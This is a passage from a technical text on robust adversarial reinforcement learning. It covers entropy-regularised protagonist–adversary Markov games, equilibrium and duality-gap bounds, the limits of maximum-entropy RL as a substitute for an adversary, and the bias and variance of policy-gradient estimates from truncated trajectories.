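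Nie and colleagues add a second control, a weight $\omega$, and train the protagonist on $\omega$ times its undisturbed value plus $1-\omega$ times its worst-case value. The short path then scores $10-20\alpha(1-\omega)$. With $\omega=0.5$ the choice of path flips at $\alpha=0.4$, as if the budget had been halved. The protagonist no longer maximises its worst-case value, so a convergence theorem for the max-min problem does not apply.

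## Adding entropy and choosing how much

The adversary models in the previous section all had both temperatures at zero. Positive temperatures add the entropy bonuses $-\tau_p\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\tau_a\log\nu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)$ to each step's reward. With finitely many actions, the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the first term raises the objective, which favours the protagonist, and the second lowers it, which favours the adversary. Reversing both signs turns the bonuses into penalties and pushes both players towards deterministic play. Cen and colleagues define the objective with the correct signs, but print them reversed in the per-state games of their section on Markov games.

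Temperatures are in units of reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the players' behaviour unchanged only if both temperatures also rise tenfold.

The bonuses are part of the return, so each player also takes future bonuses into account. The protagonist gains by steering towards states where it will have several good options. Many implementations instead add the entropy at the sampled states to the training loss and leave it out of the returns. That is simpler, but it is a different objective that the equilibrium results below do not cover.

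### Best responses and the quantal response equilibrium

Fix the adversary's policy and consider one state. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from action $a$, including later bonuses but not the bonuses for the current choice. The protagonist picks probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a\pi(a)Q(s,a)-\tau_p\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a),\qquad\sum_a\pi(a)=1.$$

With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(s,a)-\tau_p(\log\pi(a)+1)-\lambda=0$. Only $Q(s,a)$ and $\log\pi(a)$ vary with the action, so

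$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau_p\big),\qquad\nu(b\mid s)\propto\exp\big(-Q(s,b)/\tau_a\big).$$

The same calculation gives the adversary's formula, with the sign of $Q$ reversed and $Q(s,b)$ averaged over the protagonist's actions. Every action always has a positive probability. If two actions have values 8 and 6, the protagonist picks the worse one 12% of the time at $\tau_p=1$, 45% at $\tau_p=10$ and almost never at $\tau_p=0.1$.

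For any other policy $\pi'$, the one-step objective equals

$$\tau_p\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\tau_p\big)-\tau_p\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $\pi'$ is from $\pi$ and is zero only if they are equal. The best response is therefore unique. Without entropy, a player with two equally good actions could mix them in any proportion.

The two policies form a quantal response equilibrium when both formulas hold in every state and $Q$ is the value under those policies. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in 1995 to describe players with imperfect knowledge of their payoffs. Cen and colleagues explain that it corresponds to payoffs perturbed by Gumbel noise, which has a bell-like distribution with a long upper tail. A player who always picks the action that looks best after this noise is added chooses actions with exactly the exponential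 frequencies in the formulas.

Zheng and colleagues prove that a Markov game with positive temperatures, equal or not, has exactly one pair of equilibrium policies. This uniqueness follows from the convergence of soft value iteration, which Cen and colleagues analyse for equal temperatures. Given a guess at the values of the next states, each state becomes a one-shot game with entropy. This game has a unique equilibrium, and its value provides the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so every starting guess leads to the same values. Those values determine one game in each state, and therefore one pair of policies.

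Only one pair of policies is an equilibrium, but several parameter settings can produce that pair. For example, if a network outputs a score for each action and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, adding 5 to every score in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Entropy does not make a Markov game concave in the parameters

Entropy is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. Adding it to the linear payoffs of a one-shot game makes the game strongly concave in $\pi$ and strongly convex in $\nu$. The same is not true of a Markov game whose players adjust $\theta$ and $\phi$ by gradient steps.

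It can fail even when the parameters are the action probabilities themselves. Take the protagonist from the background section who must choose "go" twice in a row to earn 1, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and suppose the game ends if it refuses the first time. Writing $H(p)$ for the entropy of a choice made with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the regularised objective is

$$J=\tau_pH(p)+\gamma p\,[q+\tau_pH(q)].$$

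With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau_p=0.1$, $J$ is 0.159 at $p=q=0.3$ and 0.541 at $p=q=0.7$. A concave function would be at least 0.350 at the midpoint, $p=q=0.5$, but $J$ is 0.326 there, so it is not concave. The entropy bonus adds downward curvature, but too little to cancel the upward curvature from the product $pq$.

No temperature makes $J$ strongly concave when the parameters are softmax scores. Adding a constant to all the scores in a state leaves $J$ unchanged, and a strongly concave function cannot be flat in any direction. Fixing one score per state removes this redundancy, but $J$ is still bounded because rewards and entropies are bounded, while a strongly concave function on an unbounded space falls to minus infinity. The argument applies even to a one-shot game.

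A convergence theorem that assumes strong concavity in $\theta$ does not cover softmax policies, however much entropy one adds. Proofs for regularised Markov games can instead use the state-by-state structure of soft value iteration, which still holds.

### How far entropy moves the equilibrium

The regularised equilibrium $(\pi_\tau,\nu_\tau)$ is generally not an equilibrium of the original game. To bound the difference, let $J_0$ be the original objective, $J_\tau$ the regularised one, and $J_\tau^*$ its equilibrium value. The protagonist's entropy at each step is between 0 and $\log|\mathcal A|$, and the discount factors sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The protagonist's total bonus is therefore between 0 and $\tau_p\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, and the adversary's is between 0 and $\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|/(1-\gamma)$.

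Suppose the protagonist switches to some policy $\pi'$. In the regularised game this cannot take it above $J_\tau^*$. Removing the bonuses costs the protagonist its own bonus and gives back what the adversary's bonus had subtracted, so

$$J_0(\pi',\nu_\tau)\le J_\tau^*+\frac{\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|}{1-\gamma}.$$

The same reasoning for an adversary that switches to $\nu'$ gives

$$J_0(\pi_\tau,\nu')\ge J_\tau^*-\frac{\tau_p\log|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

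Both inequalities hold for best responses too, and subtracting them bounds the duality gap of the original game:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_\tau,\nu_\tau)\le\frac{\tau_p\log|\mathcal A|+\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the two temperatures are equal, Cen and colleagues bound the difference between the regularised and original values of any policy pair by the same expression. Applying their bound to both values in the duality gap gives twice that expression, because their bound does not use the fact that the pair is an equilibrium.

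The bound on the gap grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so long tasks need a lower temperature. With ten actions per player, equal temperatures and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is about $460\tau$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns can reach 100, and keeping the bound to 1% of that range requires a temperature of about 0.002.

The bound covers the exact regularised equilibrium, so any remaining training error must be added to it. It also requires finitely many actions. For continuous actions such as motor torques, entropy can be arbitrarily negative, so the step that bounds each entropy bonus below by zero fails.

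### A two-by-two example

Suppose each player has two actions and the protagonist's payoffs are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with the protagonist choosing the row and the adversary the column. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that the protagonist and the adversary play their first actions. If the adversary always plays its first action, the protagonist gets $4x-1$, and if it always plays its second, the protagonist gets $1-2x$. The protagonist's guarantee is the smaller of the two. It peaks at $x=1/3$, where both equal 1/3. The game is symmetric, so the adversary's Nash policy is also $y=1/3$.

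With entropy, the best-response formulas become

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x}=\frac{6y-2}{\tau_p},\qquad\log\frac{y}{1-y}=-\frac{6x-2}{\tau_a}.$$

Solving them numerically for equal temperatures gives these equilibria:

| $\tau$ | $x$ | $y$ | Protagonist's guarantee | Duality gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.362 | −0.043 | 0.493 | 2.773 |
| 1 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 0.068 | 0.311 | 1.386 |
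| 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.301 | 0.193 | 0.206 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 0.309 | 0.046 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |

The actual gap is between 18% and 33% of the bound. Even so, the protagonist's guarantee falls by about 80% at $\tau=1$, from 0.333 to 0.068. At $\tau=2$ it is negative, although the protagonist could guarantee 0 by flipping a fair coin.

The adversary's bonus causes this by pulling it towards an even split. For the adversary to play its first action only about a third of the time, that action must be clearly worse for it, which requires $x$ to be above 1/3. Without the bonus, it would respond to such an $x$ by always playing its second action.

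Training would not reveal this weakness. At $\tau=1$ the protagonist earns 0.315 on average against the regularised adversary, close to the Nash value. Its guarantee is 0.068, but finding this would require testing it against an adversary trained without the entropy bonus.

### Regularising one player or both

The two temperatures have different effects on the protagonist. With $\tau_p=1$ and $\tau_a=0$, the protagonist maximises its guarantee plus its own entropy. Just above $x=1/3$ the guarantee falls with slope 2, while entropy rises with slope $\log2\approx0.69$, so the best choice remains 1/3. The adversary moves instead, to $y=0.218$. The protagonist keeps its full guarantee until $\tau_p$ exceeds $2/\log2\approx2.9$.

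When $\tau_p=0$ and $\tau_a=1$, the adversary stays at $y=1/3$, but the protagonist moves to $x=0.449$ and its guarantee falls to 0.10. Most of the loss in the guarantee at $\tau=1$ therefore comes from the adversary's temperature.

The regularised robust objective shows why. In a one-shot game, if $Q(b)$ is the protagonist's expected payoff when the adversary plays $b$, the adversary's best response leaves the protagonist with

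$$-\tau_a\log\sum_b\exp\big(-Q(b)/\tau_a\big),$$

plus its own entropy bonus. When $\tau_a$ is small, this is close to the worst payoff. When $\tau_a$ is large, it is close to the average payoff over the adversary's actions, minus the constant $\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|$. A high adversary temperature thus trains the protagonist for average disturbances instead of the worst one.

Regularising only the protagonist can cause problems. If its best unregularised policy never uses some action, any positive $\tau_p$ makes it play that action with some probability. Setting $\tau_a=0$ also makes the adversary's best response discontinuous. In the example, the adversary switches from always playing its first action to always playing its second as $x$ passes 1/3, which puts a kink in the robust objective. With a positive $\tau_a$, the response changes smoothly.

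Cen and colleagues' convergence results for one-shot games also hold when the players have different temperatures, provided both are positive. The larger temperature limits the step size and the smaller one determines the speed of convergence, so fast convergence is no longer guaranteed if either is zero. For a robust protagonist, it is reasonable to start with positive temperatures for both players and keep $\tau_a$ as low as stable training allows.

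### Fixed and decreasing temperatures

With a fixed temperature, one decides how large a duality gap is acceptable and works backwards. Cen and colleagues allow half of the gap for the effect of entropy and half for incomplete convergence. For a total gap of $\varepsilon$ in a one-shot game, they set

$$\tau=\frac{\varepsilon/4}{\log|\mathcal A|+\log|\mathcal B|}.$$

In the two-by-two game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, this gives $\tau\approx0.018$, while the tighter equilibrium bound would allow about 0.036. Training longer at a fixed temperature brings the players closer to the regularised equilibrium, but not to the Nash equilibrium.

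Their methods need a number of iterations roughly proportional to $1/\tau$, so starting at a very low temperature is slow. Training can instead start at a high temperature and lower it in stages, beginning each stage from the previous solution. In the example, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1 moves the protagonist from 0.466 to 0.404 to 0.346, so each solution is a better starting point for the next than an even split would be. Cen and colleagues suggest that such a schedule may work better in practice, but they do not analyse one.

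Decreasing the temperature $\tau$ during training can remove the regularisation bias in the limit. If $\tau$ falls too quickly, the game becomes nearly unregularised before the players' strategies converge, and a convergence theorem for fixed $\tau$ no longer applies. The temperature also affects the noise in the gradient estimates and whether simultaneous updates cycle.

### Can entropy replace the adversary?

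Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains an agent with an entropy bonus and no adversary. If the bonus alone made policies robust, training an adversary would be unnecessary. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, argued that maximum-entropy RL is equivalent to a game against an adversary that chooses the reward function. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, described which rewards the adversary may choose and extended the analysis to transition probabilities.

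#### Changes to the reward

Let the adversary subtract $\Delta(s,a)$ from the reward, so that the agent receives $r'=r-\Delta$. A simple version of the allowed set contains all changes that satisfy

$$\sum_a\exp\big(\Delta(s,a)/\tau\big)\le1\quad\text{in every state.}$$

For any such change, the policy's expected return under $r'$ is at least its expected return under $r$ plus its entropy bonus. The two are equal for the worst change, $\Delta(s,a)=\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$.

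Eysenbach and Levine use a larger set, which for $\tau=1$ requires the expected sum over time of $\log\sum_a\exp\Delta(s_t,a)$ to be at most $\varepsilon$. Their theorem equates the worst-case return with the maximum-entropy objective for positive $\varepsilon$. However, carrying $\varepsilon$ through the proof lowers the worst-case return by $\varepsilon$, so the two are equal only when $\varepsilon=0$.

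A more serious problem is that the adversary can never reduce a reward. The exponentials in the simple version can sum to at most 1 only if none of them exceeds 1, so $\Delta$ is never positive. Take Eysenbach and Levine's example of two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. At $\tau=1$ the maximum-entropy policy plays the first 73% of the time, and the worst allowed change gives both actions a reward of 2.31. The guaranteed return of 2.31 is higher than the 1.73 that the policy earns on the original rewards, which are outside the allowed set. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the reward used for training.

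Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, fix this by replacing the entropy bonus with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. The condition on the adversary becomes

$$\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\exp\big(\Delta(s,a)/\tau\big)\le1,$$

and every allowed $r'$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\gamma^t r'_t\;\ge\;\mathbb E_\pi\sum_t\gamma^t\Big[r_t-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

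If $\pi_0$ is uniform, the new objective differs from the entropy objective by a constant $\tau\log|\mathcal A|$ per step, so the optimal policy is the same with discounting over an infinite horizon. The set now includes the original reward and some reductions. In the two-action example, the worst change lowers the first action's reward by 0.38 and raises the second's by 0.62, so both equal 1.62. A policy that always plays the first action could have its reward reduced to close to 1.31, because the adversary can lower that action's reward by nearly $\log 2$ if it raises the other's enough. The maximum-entropy policy is therefore more robust within this set.

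The set is still narrow. Because the exponential function is convex, the condition implies $\sum_a\pi_0(a\mid s)\Delta(s,a)\le0$. With a uniform reference, the average reward over the actions in a state cannot fall, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising another in the same state. The guarantee does not cover a change that only makes one action less rewarding. Brekelmans and colleagues show this trade-off in a grid world where the agent collects a reward pill and loses points for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the adversary reduces the reward for moving towards it and increases the reward for moving towards the water.

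The reference policy also changes the effect of temperature. Eysenbach and Levine concluded in an appendix that a higher temperature leaves the policy robust to fewer reward functions, which follows when the set of reward functions is defined without a reference policy. Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite when the set includes one. In the two-action example, the largest possible cut to one payoff approaches 0.07 at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.69 at $\tau=1$, but the guaranteed return falls from 1.93 to 1.62.

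#### Changes to the dynamics

Eysenbach and Levine's result on transition probabilities covers episodes of $T$ steps with positive rewards. Instead of $r$, the agent trains on

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s_t,a_t)+\mathcal H[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t],$$

where the second term is the entropy of the next state. The adversary replaces the transition probabilities $p$ with $\tilde p$, subject to

$$\mathbb E\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\le\varepsilon.$$

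The ratio is large wherever the adversary makes a likely transition rare. According to the theorem, the agent's maximum-entropy objective under $\tilde p$, with the original reward, is at least $T\exp(J_{\text{MaxEnt}})$, where $J_{\text{MaxEnt}}$ is the agent's training objective with $\bar r$.

The printed bound fails when there is one step, one possible next state and four actions that all give a reward of 1. A uniform policy then has $\bar r=0$ and entropy $\log4$, so the bound is 4, but the objective it is supposed to bound is only $1+\log4\approx2.39$. The proof omits a factor of $e^{-\varepsilon}$. Restoring it with $\varepsilon=\log4$, the smallest budget that includes the original dynamics, gives a bound of 1, which equals the reward for each action.

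Eysenbach and Levine show that a policy with more entropy has a larger budget $\varepsilon$, and they recommend a higher temperature for more robustness. But with the missing factor restored, a larger budget also weakens the bound.

The allowed set does not match the disturbances that robust training usually targets. If the next state has Gaussian noise and the adversary shifts its mean without adding noise, as a steady extra force on a robot would, the limit above is infinite on an unbounded state space. Computing $\bar r$ also requires knowing how random the dynamics are, unless the noise is the same everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine note this difficulty and say that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust to the more conventional sets used in control theory.

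#### Evidence from experiments

Their simulations from 2021 do show a benefit. An ordinary agent learned a single route for pushing a puck to a goal, and failed when they placed an obstacle across it. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst displacement of the hole for each policy. Only the maximum-entropy agent coped with displacements of 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither agent coped with larger ones. With a large entropy weight, the maximum-entropy agent also did at least about as well as Tessler and colleagues' two adversarial methods when body masses changed.

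In these tasks there were several good ways to succeed, and entropy kept the agent using more than one. Entropy helps much less when the safe option has a lower reward than the risky one. In the fork from the previous section, the short path gives a reward of 10, or $-10$ after a wrong action at its dangerous step, and the long path always gives 6. Suppose each path contains one choice between two actions, so that the longer path doesn't earn extra entropy. With no adversary and $\tau=1$, the agent takes the short path 96% of the time. If worst-case errors then occur at the dangerous step 30% of the time, its average reward is about 4.1. The two paths become equally likely only at a temperature of about 6. An agent trained against takeovers with $\alpha=0.3$ and no entropy bonus takes the long path every time and gets 6.

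## Estimating both players' gradients from truncated trajectories

Training estimates both players' gradients from $B$ trajectories of $H$ steps each. Longer trajectories reduce the bias and more trajectories reduce the noise, but both take more simulation time, so bounds on the two errors help in choosing $H$ and $B$.

### One batch for two gradients

Write the payoff at step $h$, including both entropy bonuses, as

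$$c_h=r_h-\tau_p\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)+\tau_a\log\nu_\phi(b_h\mid s_h),$$

and let $u_t$ and $v_t$ be the scores of the protagonist and the adversary at step $t$. Each trajectory then gives two GPOMDP estimates:

$$g_\theta=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^hc_h\sum_{t=0}^{h}u_t,\qquad g_\phi=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^hc_h\sum_{t=0}^{h}v_t.$$

The payoffs are the same in both, and only the scores differ.

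The payoff itself depends on $\theta$, so differentiating $J$ also produces a term $-\tau_pu_h$ at each step. The estimator can omit this term because the score $u_h$ has mean zero. The same holds for the adversary.

The protagonist's gradient estimate has to include the adversary's entropy bonus, because the protagonist's earlier actions influence which states the players reach, and the adversary's entropy may differ between states. If an implementation gives each player only its own bonus, the two players no longer optimise the same function, and results for the zero-sum game don't apply.

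Zheng and colleagues group the terms by action instead of by reward. Their minimising player corresponds to the adversary here, whose estimate becomes

$$g_\phi=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^tv_t\Big(\widehat Q(s_t,a_t,b_t)-\tau_p\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\tau_a\log\nu_\phi(b_t\mid s_t)\Big).$$

Here $\widehat Q$ estimates the current reward plus all later payoffs, and the two logarithms add the current bonuses. If $\widehat Q$ is the discounted sum over the rest of the same trajectory, this is the GPOMDP estimate with its terms reordered.

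One batch of trajectories can be used to estimate both players' gradients only at the pair of policies that generated it. If the adversary updates first, the old trajectories don't represent the new pair, and the protagonist needs a fresh batch or a correction. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm, PANDA, can't use one batch for both gradients, because it trains an approximate best response to each player's current policy and so needs the two gradients at different policy pairs.

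### The bias from cutting trajectories off

Suppose every score has length at most $G$ and every reward is between $-R$ and $R$, and set both temperatures to zero for now. The truncated estimate leaves out all terms with $h\ge H$. Each contains $h+1$ scores and a discounted reward of at most $\gamma^hR$, so the bias is at most

$$\sum_{h=H}^{\infty}(h+1)GR\gamma^h=GR\Big(\frac{H+1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\gamma^H.$$

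For $G=2$, $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this is about 6.2 at $H=50$, 0.058 at $H=100$ and 0.0004 at $H=150$.

The calculation treats the scores as if they all pointed in the same direction. In fact, scores at different times are uncorrelated. Given everything that happened before the protagonist chose $a_t$, the score $u_t$ has mean zero, so its product with any earlier score also has mean zero. The squared lengths therefore add up:

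$$\mathbb E\Big\|\sum_{t=0}^{h}u_t\Big\|^2=\sum_{t=0}^{h}\mathbb E\|u_t\|^2\le(h+1)G^2.$$

The typical length of the sum is thus at most $G\sqrt{h+1}$ instead of $G(h+1)$. Because the square root is concave, adding up the omitted terms now gives

$$\text{bias}\le\frac{GR\,\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{H+\frac1{1-\gamma}}.$$

In the example, the bound falls to 0.80 at $H=50$ and 0.0056 at $H=100$. Setting $H=0$ bounds the norm of the whole gradient by $GR/(1-\gamma)^{3/2}$, or about 63. A bias of 0.8 is small compared with that limit, but it could still hide a gradient close to zero.

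### The noise from a finite batch

The variance of a gradient estimate is its expected squared distance from its mean. It is at most the estimate's expected squared length, which is easier to bound.

For REINFORCE, the discounted return is at most $R/(1-\gamma)$ in size, and the sum of $H$ scores has an expected squared length of at most $HG^2$. For a batch of $B$ independent trajectories,

$$\mathrm{Var}\le\frac{HG^2R^2}{B(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

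This bound grows with $H$, because each extra step adds another noisy score that multiplies the whole return.

For GPOMDP, let $S_h=\sum_{t\le h}u_t$, so that $g_\theta=\sum_h\gamma^hr_hS_h$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with $\gamma^h$ split evenly between two factors, gives

$$\|g_\theta\|^2\le\Big(\sum_h\gamma^hr_h^2\Big)\Big(\sum_h\gamma^h\|S_h\|^2\Big)\le\frac{R^2}{1-\gamma}\sum_h\gamma^h\|S_h\|^2.$$

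The expected value of $\|S_h\|^2$ is at most $(h+1)G^2$, and $\sum_h(h+1)\gamma^h$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}\le\frac{G^2R^2}{B(1-\gamma)^3},$$

however long the trajectories are. A late reward still multiplies many scores, but discounting shrinks it faster than the scores accumulate.

Many analyses skip the argument about uncorrelated scores and use $\|S_h\|\le(h+1)G$. This gives the bound $G^2R^2/(B(1-\gamma)^4)$, which is ten times larger at $\gamma=0.9$ and a hundred times larger at $\gamma=0.99$. The table below shows how many trajectories each bound requires for a root-mean-square error of at most 2, again with $G=2$ and $R=1$.

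| Bound | $\gamma=0.9$, $H=100$ | $\gamma=0.99$, $H=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| GPOMDP | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| GPOMDP, cruder bound | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. An error of 2 is about 3% of the largest possible gradient at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 0.1% at $\gamma=0.99$, so the target in the second column is much stricter in relative terms.

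A small example shows that GPOMDP can have much lower variance than REINFORCE, which upper bounds alone can't show. The game has a single state, where the protagonist chooses between two actions with equal probability and always receives a reward of 1. The policy's one parameter is the log-odds of the first action, so each score is $+1/2$ or $-1/2$. The true gradient is zero because the protagonist's actions don't affect the reward. At $\gamma=0.9$ and $H=100$, the gradient estimate from one trajectory has a variance of 2,500 with REINFORCE and 132 with GPOMDP. Doubling $H$ doubles the REINFORCE variance and leaves the GPOMDP variance unchanged. The GPOMDP bound for $G=1/2$ is 250, about twice the actual variance.

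The variance bounds use only the average squared length of a score, so $G$ does not have to bound the longest possible score. A tabular softmax policy has one parameter for each state and action, and the average squared length of its score in a state is $1-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)^2$, which is below 1. The GPOMDP bound for such a policy is therefore below $R^2/(B(1-\gamma)^3)$, and 250 trajectories are enough for an error of 2. No comparable constant holds for all neural network policies.

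#### A weak adversary needs a larger batch

In the takeover model with both temperatures kept at zero, the adversary's action counts with probability $\alpha$. Its scores matter only at the steps it controls, so its gradient estimate should omit the scores from other steps. The variance bound then scales with $\alpha$, and the noise with $\sqrt\alpha$. But for a given set of visited states and action values, the adversary's gradient scales with $\alpha$, so a smaller $\alpha$ makes the noise larger relative to the gradient. At $\alpha=0.1$, the adversary needs roughly nine times as many trajectories as the protagonist for the same relative accuracy. Raising the adversary's step size speeds up its learning but also amplifies its noise.

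### What entropy adds to the noise

With a positive temperature, the payoff contains $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which grows without limit as the action's probability falls to zero. A single trajectory can therefore produce an arbitrarily large gradient estimate. The estimate's variance is still finite because the protagonist rarely chooses such actions. An action with probability $p$ adds $p(\log p)^2$ to the average squared bonus, which is at most $4/e^2\approx0.54$. At $p=0.001$, the squared bonus is about 48, but it adds only 0.048 to the average.

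Ding, Zhang and Lavaei (2021), in *Beyond Exact Gradients*, used this fact to analyse a single agent with a softmax policy. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and temperature $\tau$, they bound the bias of the truncated GPOMDP estimator by

$$\frac{2(R+\tau\log|\mathcal A|)\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\Big(H+\frac1{1-\gamma}\Big),$$

which is the first bias bound above with $G=2$ and the largest average entropy bonus added to the reward. Their variance bound for one trajectory is

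$$\frac{12R^2+24\tau^2(\log|\mathcal A|)^2}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

The proof assumes that $\sum_ap_a(\log p_a)^2$ is largest for a uniform policy, where it equals $(\log|\mathcal A|)^2$. This is true for three or more actions but not for two. With two actions, the sum reaches 0.563 when one action has a probability of about 0.16, while $(\log2)^2$ is 0.480. The variance bound still holds because the proof uses a bound of 2 on the norm of the score, and the norm of a softmax score is at most $\sqrt2$.

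The factor $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ again comes from ignoring that scores are uncorrelated. A sharper bound is possible for both players. Let

$$C=R+\tau_p\log|\mathcal A|+\tau_a\log|\mathcal B|,$$

with 0.75 in place of $\log2$ for a player with only two actions. In any state, the average squared payoff is then at most $C^2$. The payoff $c_h$ is correlated with the current score $u_h$, but once the state is known it tells us nothing more about earlier scores. Splitting $S_h$ into $S_{h-1}$ and $u_h$ and using $\|x+y\|^2\le2\|x\|^2+2\|y\|^2$ gives

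$$\mathbb E\big[c_h^2\|S_h\|^2\big]\le2(h+1)G^2C^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mathrm{Var}\le\frac{2G^2C^2}{B(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The same bound holds for the adversary's gradient, and replacing $R$ by $C$ extends both bias bounds to the game with entropy. With ten actions per player, both temperatures at 0.1 and the earlier values of $G$, $R$ and $\gamma$, the gradient estimate from a batch of 1,000 trajectories has a root-mean-square error of at most 4.1. For a single agent with ten actions and $\tau=0.1$, the bound is about 12,000 per trajectory, while Ding and colleagues' bound is 133,000.

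If the action set is small, an implementation can avoid the unbounded logarithms by computing each state's entropy exactly. In the protagonist's estimate, the exact entropies of both players at step $h$ replace the sampled bonuses wherever they multiply scores from earlier steps. At the current step, the protagonist's own bonus contributes $\tau_p$ times the gradient of its policy's entropy. The expected gradient doesn't change, and for softmax policies every term is bounded.

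### Why a fixed batch can fail

Even when the variance is bounded, the gradient may be too small relative to the noise to be useful. Ding and colleagues illustrate the flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero, with a single choice between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1, at a temperature of 1. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the better action and $p$ its probability. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $p(1-p)(1-x)$, so the optimum is at $x=1$. The last column shows the batch size at which the noise is as large as the gradient.

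| $x$ | $p$ | Gradient | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 19 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | 203 |
| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.00050 | 26,000 |

When a policy almost always takes the worse action, estimating the direction of its gradient requires a very large batch. Near the optimum, both actions are common, so the direction is much easier to estimate.

Ding and colleagues therefore train in two phases. The first uses a large batch and a constant step size until the policy's error falls below a threshold $\varepsilon_0$. The second uses a decreasing step size and a batch that depends on the final target $\varepsilon$. Their theorem requires

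$$B_1\ge\max\Big\{\frac{30\sigma^2}{C_1\varepsilon_0\delta},\ \frac{6\sigma T_1\log T_1}{\bar\Delta L}\Big\},\qquad B_2\ge\frac{\sigma^2\log(T_2+t_0)}{6C_2\delta\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance bound of the estimator, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $L$ is the smoothness constant, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the lengths of the phases. The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$, which correspond to $c$ in the PL condition, measure how large the squared gradient must be relative to the remaining error in each phase. The quantity $\bar\Delta$ bounds the distance from the optimal parameters during training with exact gradients, and $t_0$ sets the initial step size of the second phase. The total number of samples grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

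The printed value of $B_2$ contains a slip. Substituting it into the proof makes the corresponding part of the failure probability $6\delta$ instead of $\delta/6$, so the 6 belongs in the numerator. The correction does not change the growth rate. The labels "large" and "small" for the two batches also stop being accurate when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, because $B_1$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$, while $B_2$ grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ and eventually exceeds it.

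The theorem can't be used to set batch sizes in practice because it requires $T_1$ to be at least $(6D/(\delta\varepsilon_0))^{8L/(C_1\log2)}$, where $D$ is the initial error. For one state and two actions, with $R=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, the exponent is more than 2 million. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this exponential dependence suggests their bounds are not tight. The theorem also covers only one agent and only the random-horizon estimator described next. In practice, it suggests starting from a policy that is close to uniform, or using a larger batch when the policy is nearly deterministic.

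### Fixed or random trajectory lengths

A random trajectory length can remove the truncation bias entirely. The simplest way is to replace discounting with actual random stopping, which ends each trajectory with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. If $T$ is the index of the last step, the protagonist's estimate is

$$g_\theta=\sum_{h=0}^{T}c_h\sum_{t=0}^{h}u_t.$$

This estimate is unbiased. Without entropy regularisation, the variance of the estimate from one trajectory is below $3G^2R^2/(1-\gamma)^3$. This bound is three times the one for a fixed horizon, but the average trajectory is only $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps long.

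Ding and colleagues' random-horizon estimator uses two random lengths. It first runs the policy for $T$ steps, where $T$ equals $h$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^h$, and keeps only the last state and action. It then continues for another random number of steps $T'$, which is at least $h$ with probability $\gamma^{h/2}$, and discounts those payoffs by $\gamma^{h/2}$. The two factors multiply to the correct weight $\gamma^h$. The estimate is the score of the kept action times the sum of these payoffs, divided by $1-\gamma$. It is unbiased, and its variance is at most

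$$\frac{8\big(R^2+\tau^2(\log|\mathcal A|)^2\big)}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}.$$

The table compares the choices at $\gamma=0.9$ in the single-state game with a constant reward of 1. The last column is the variance times the average number of steps, which measures the simulation time needed for a given accuracy.

| Estimator | Average steps | Variance | Variance × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, $H=100$ | 100 | 2,500 | 250,000 |
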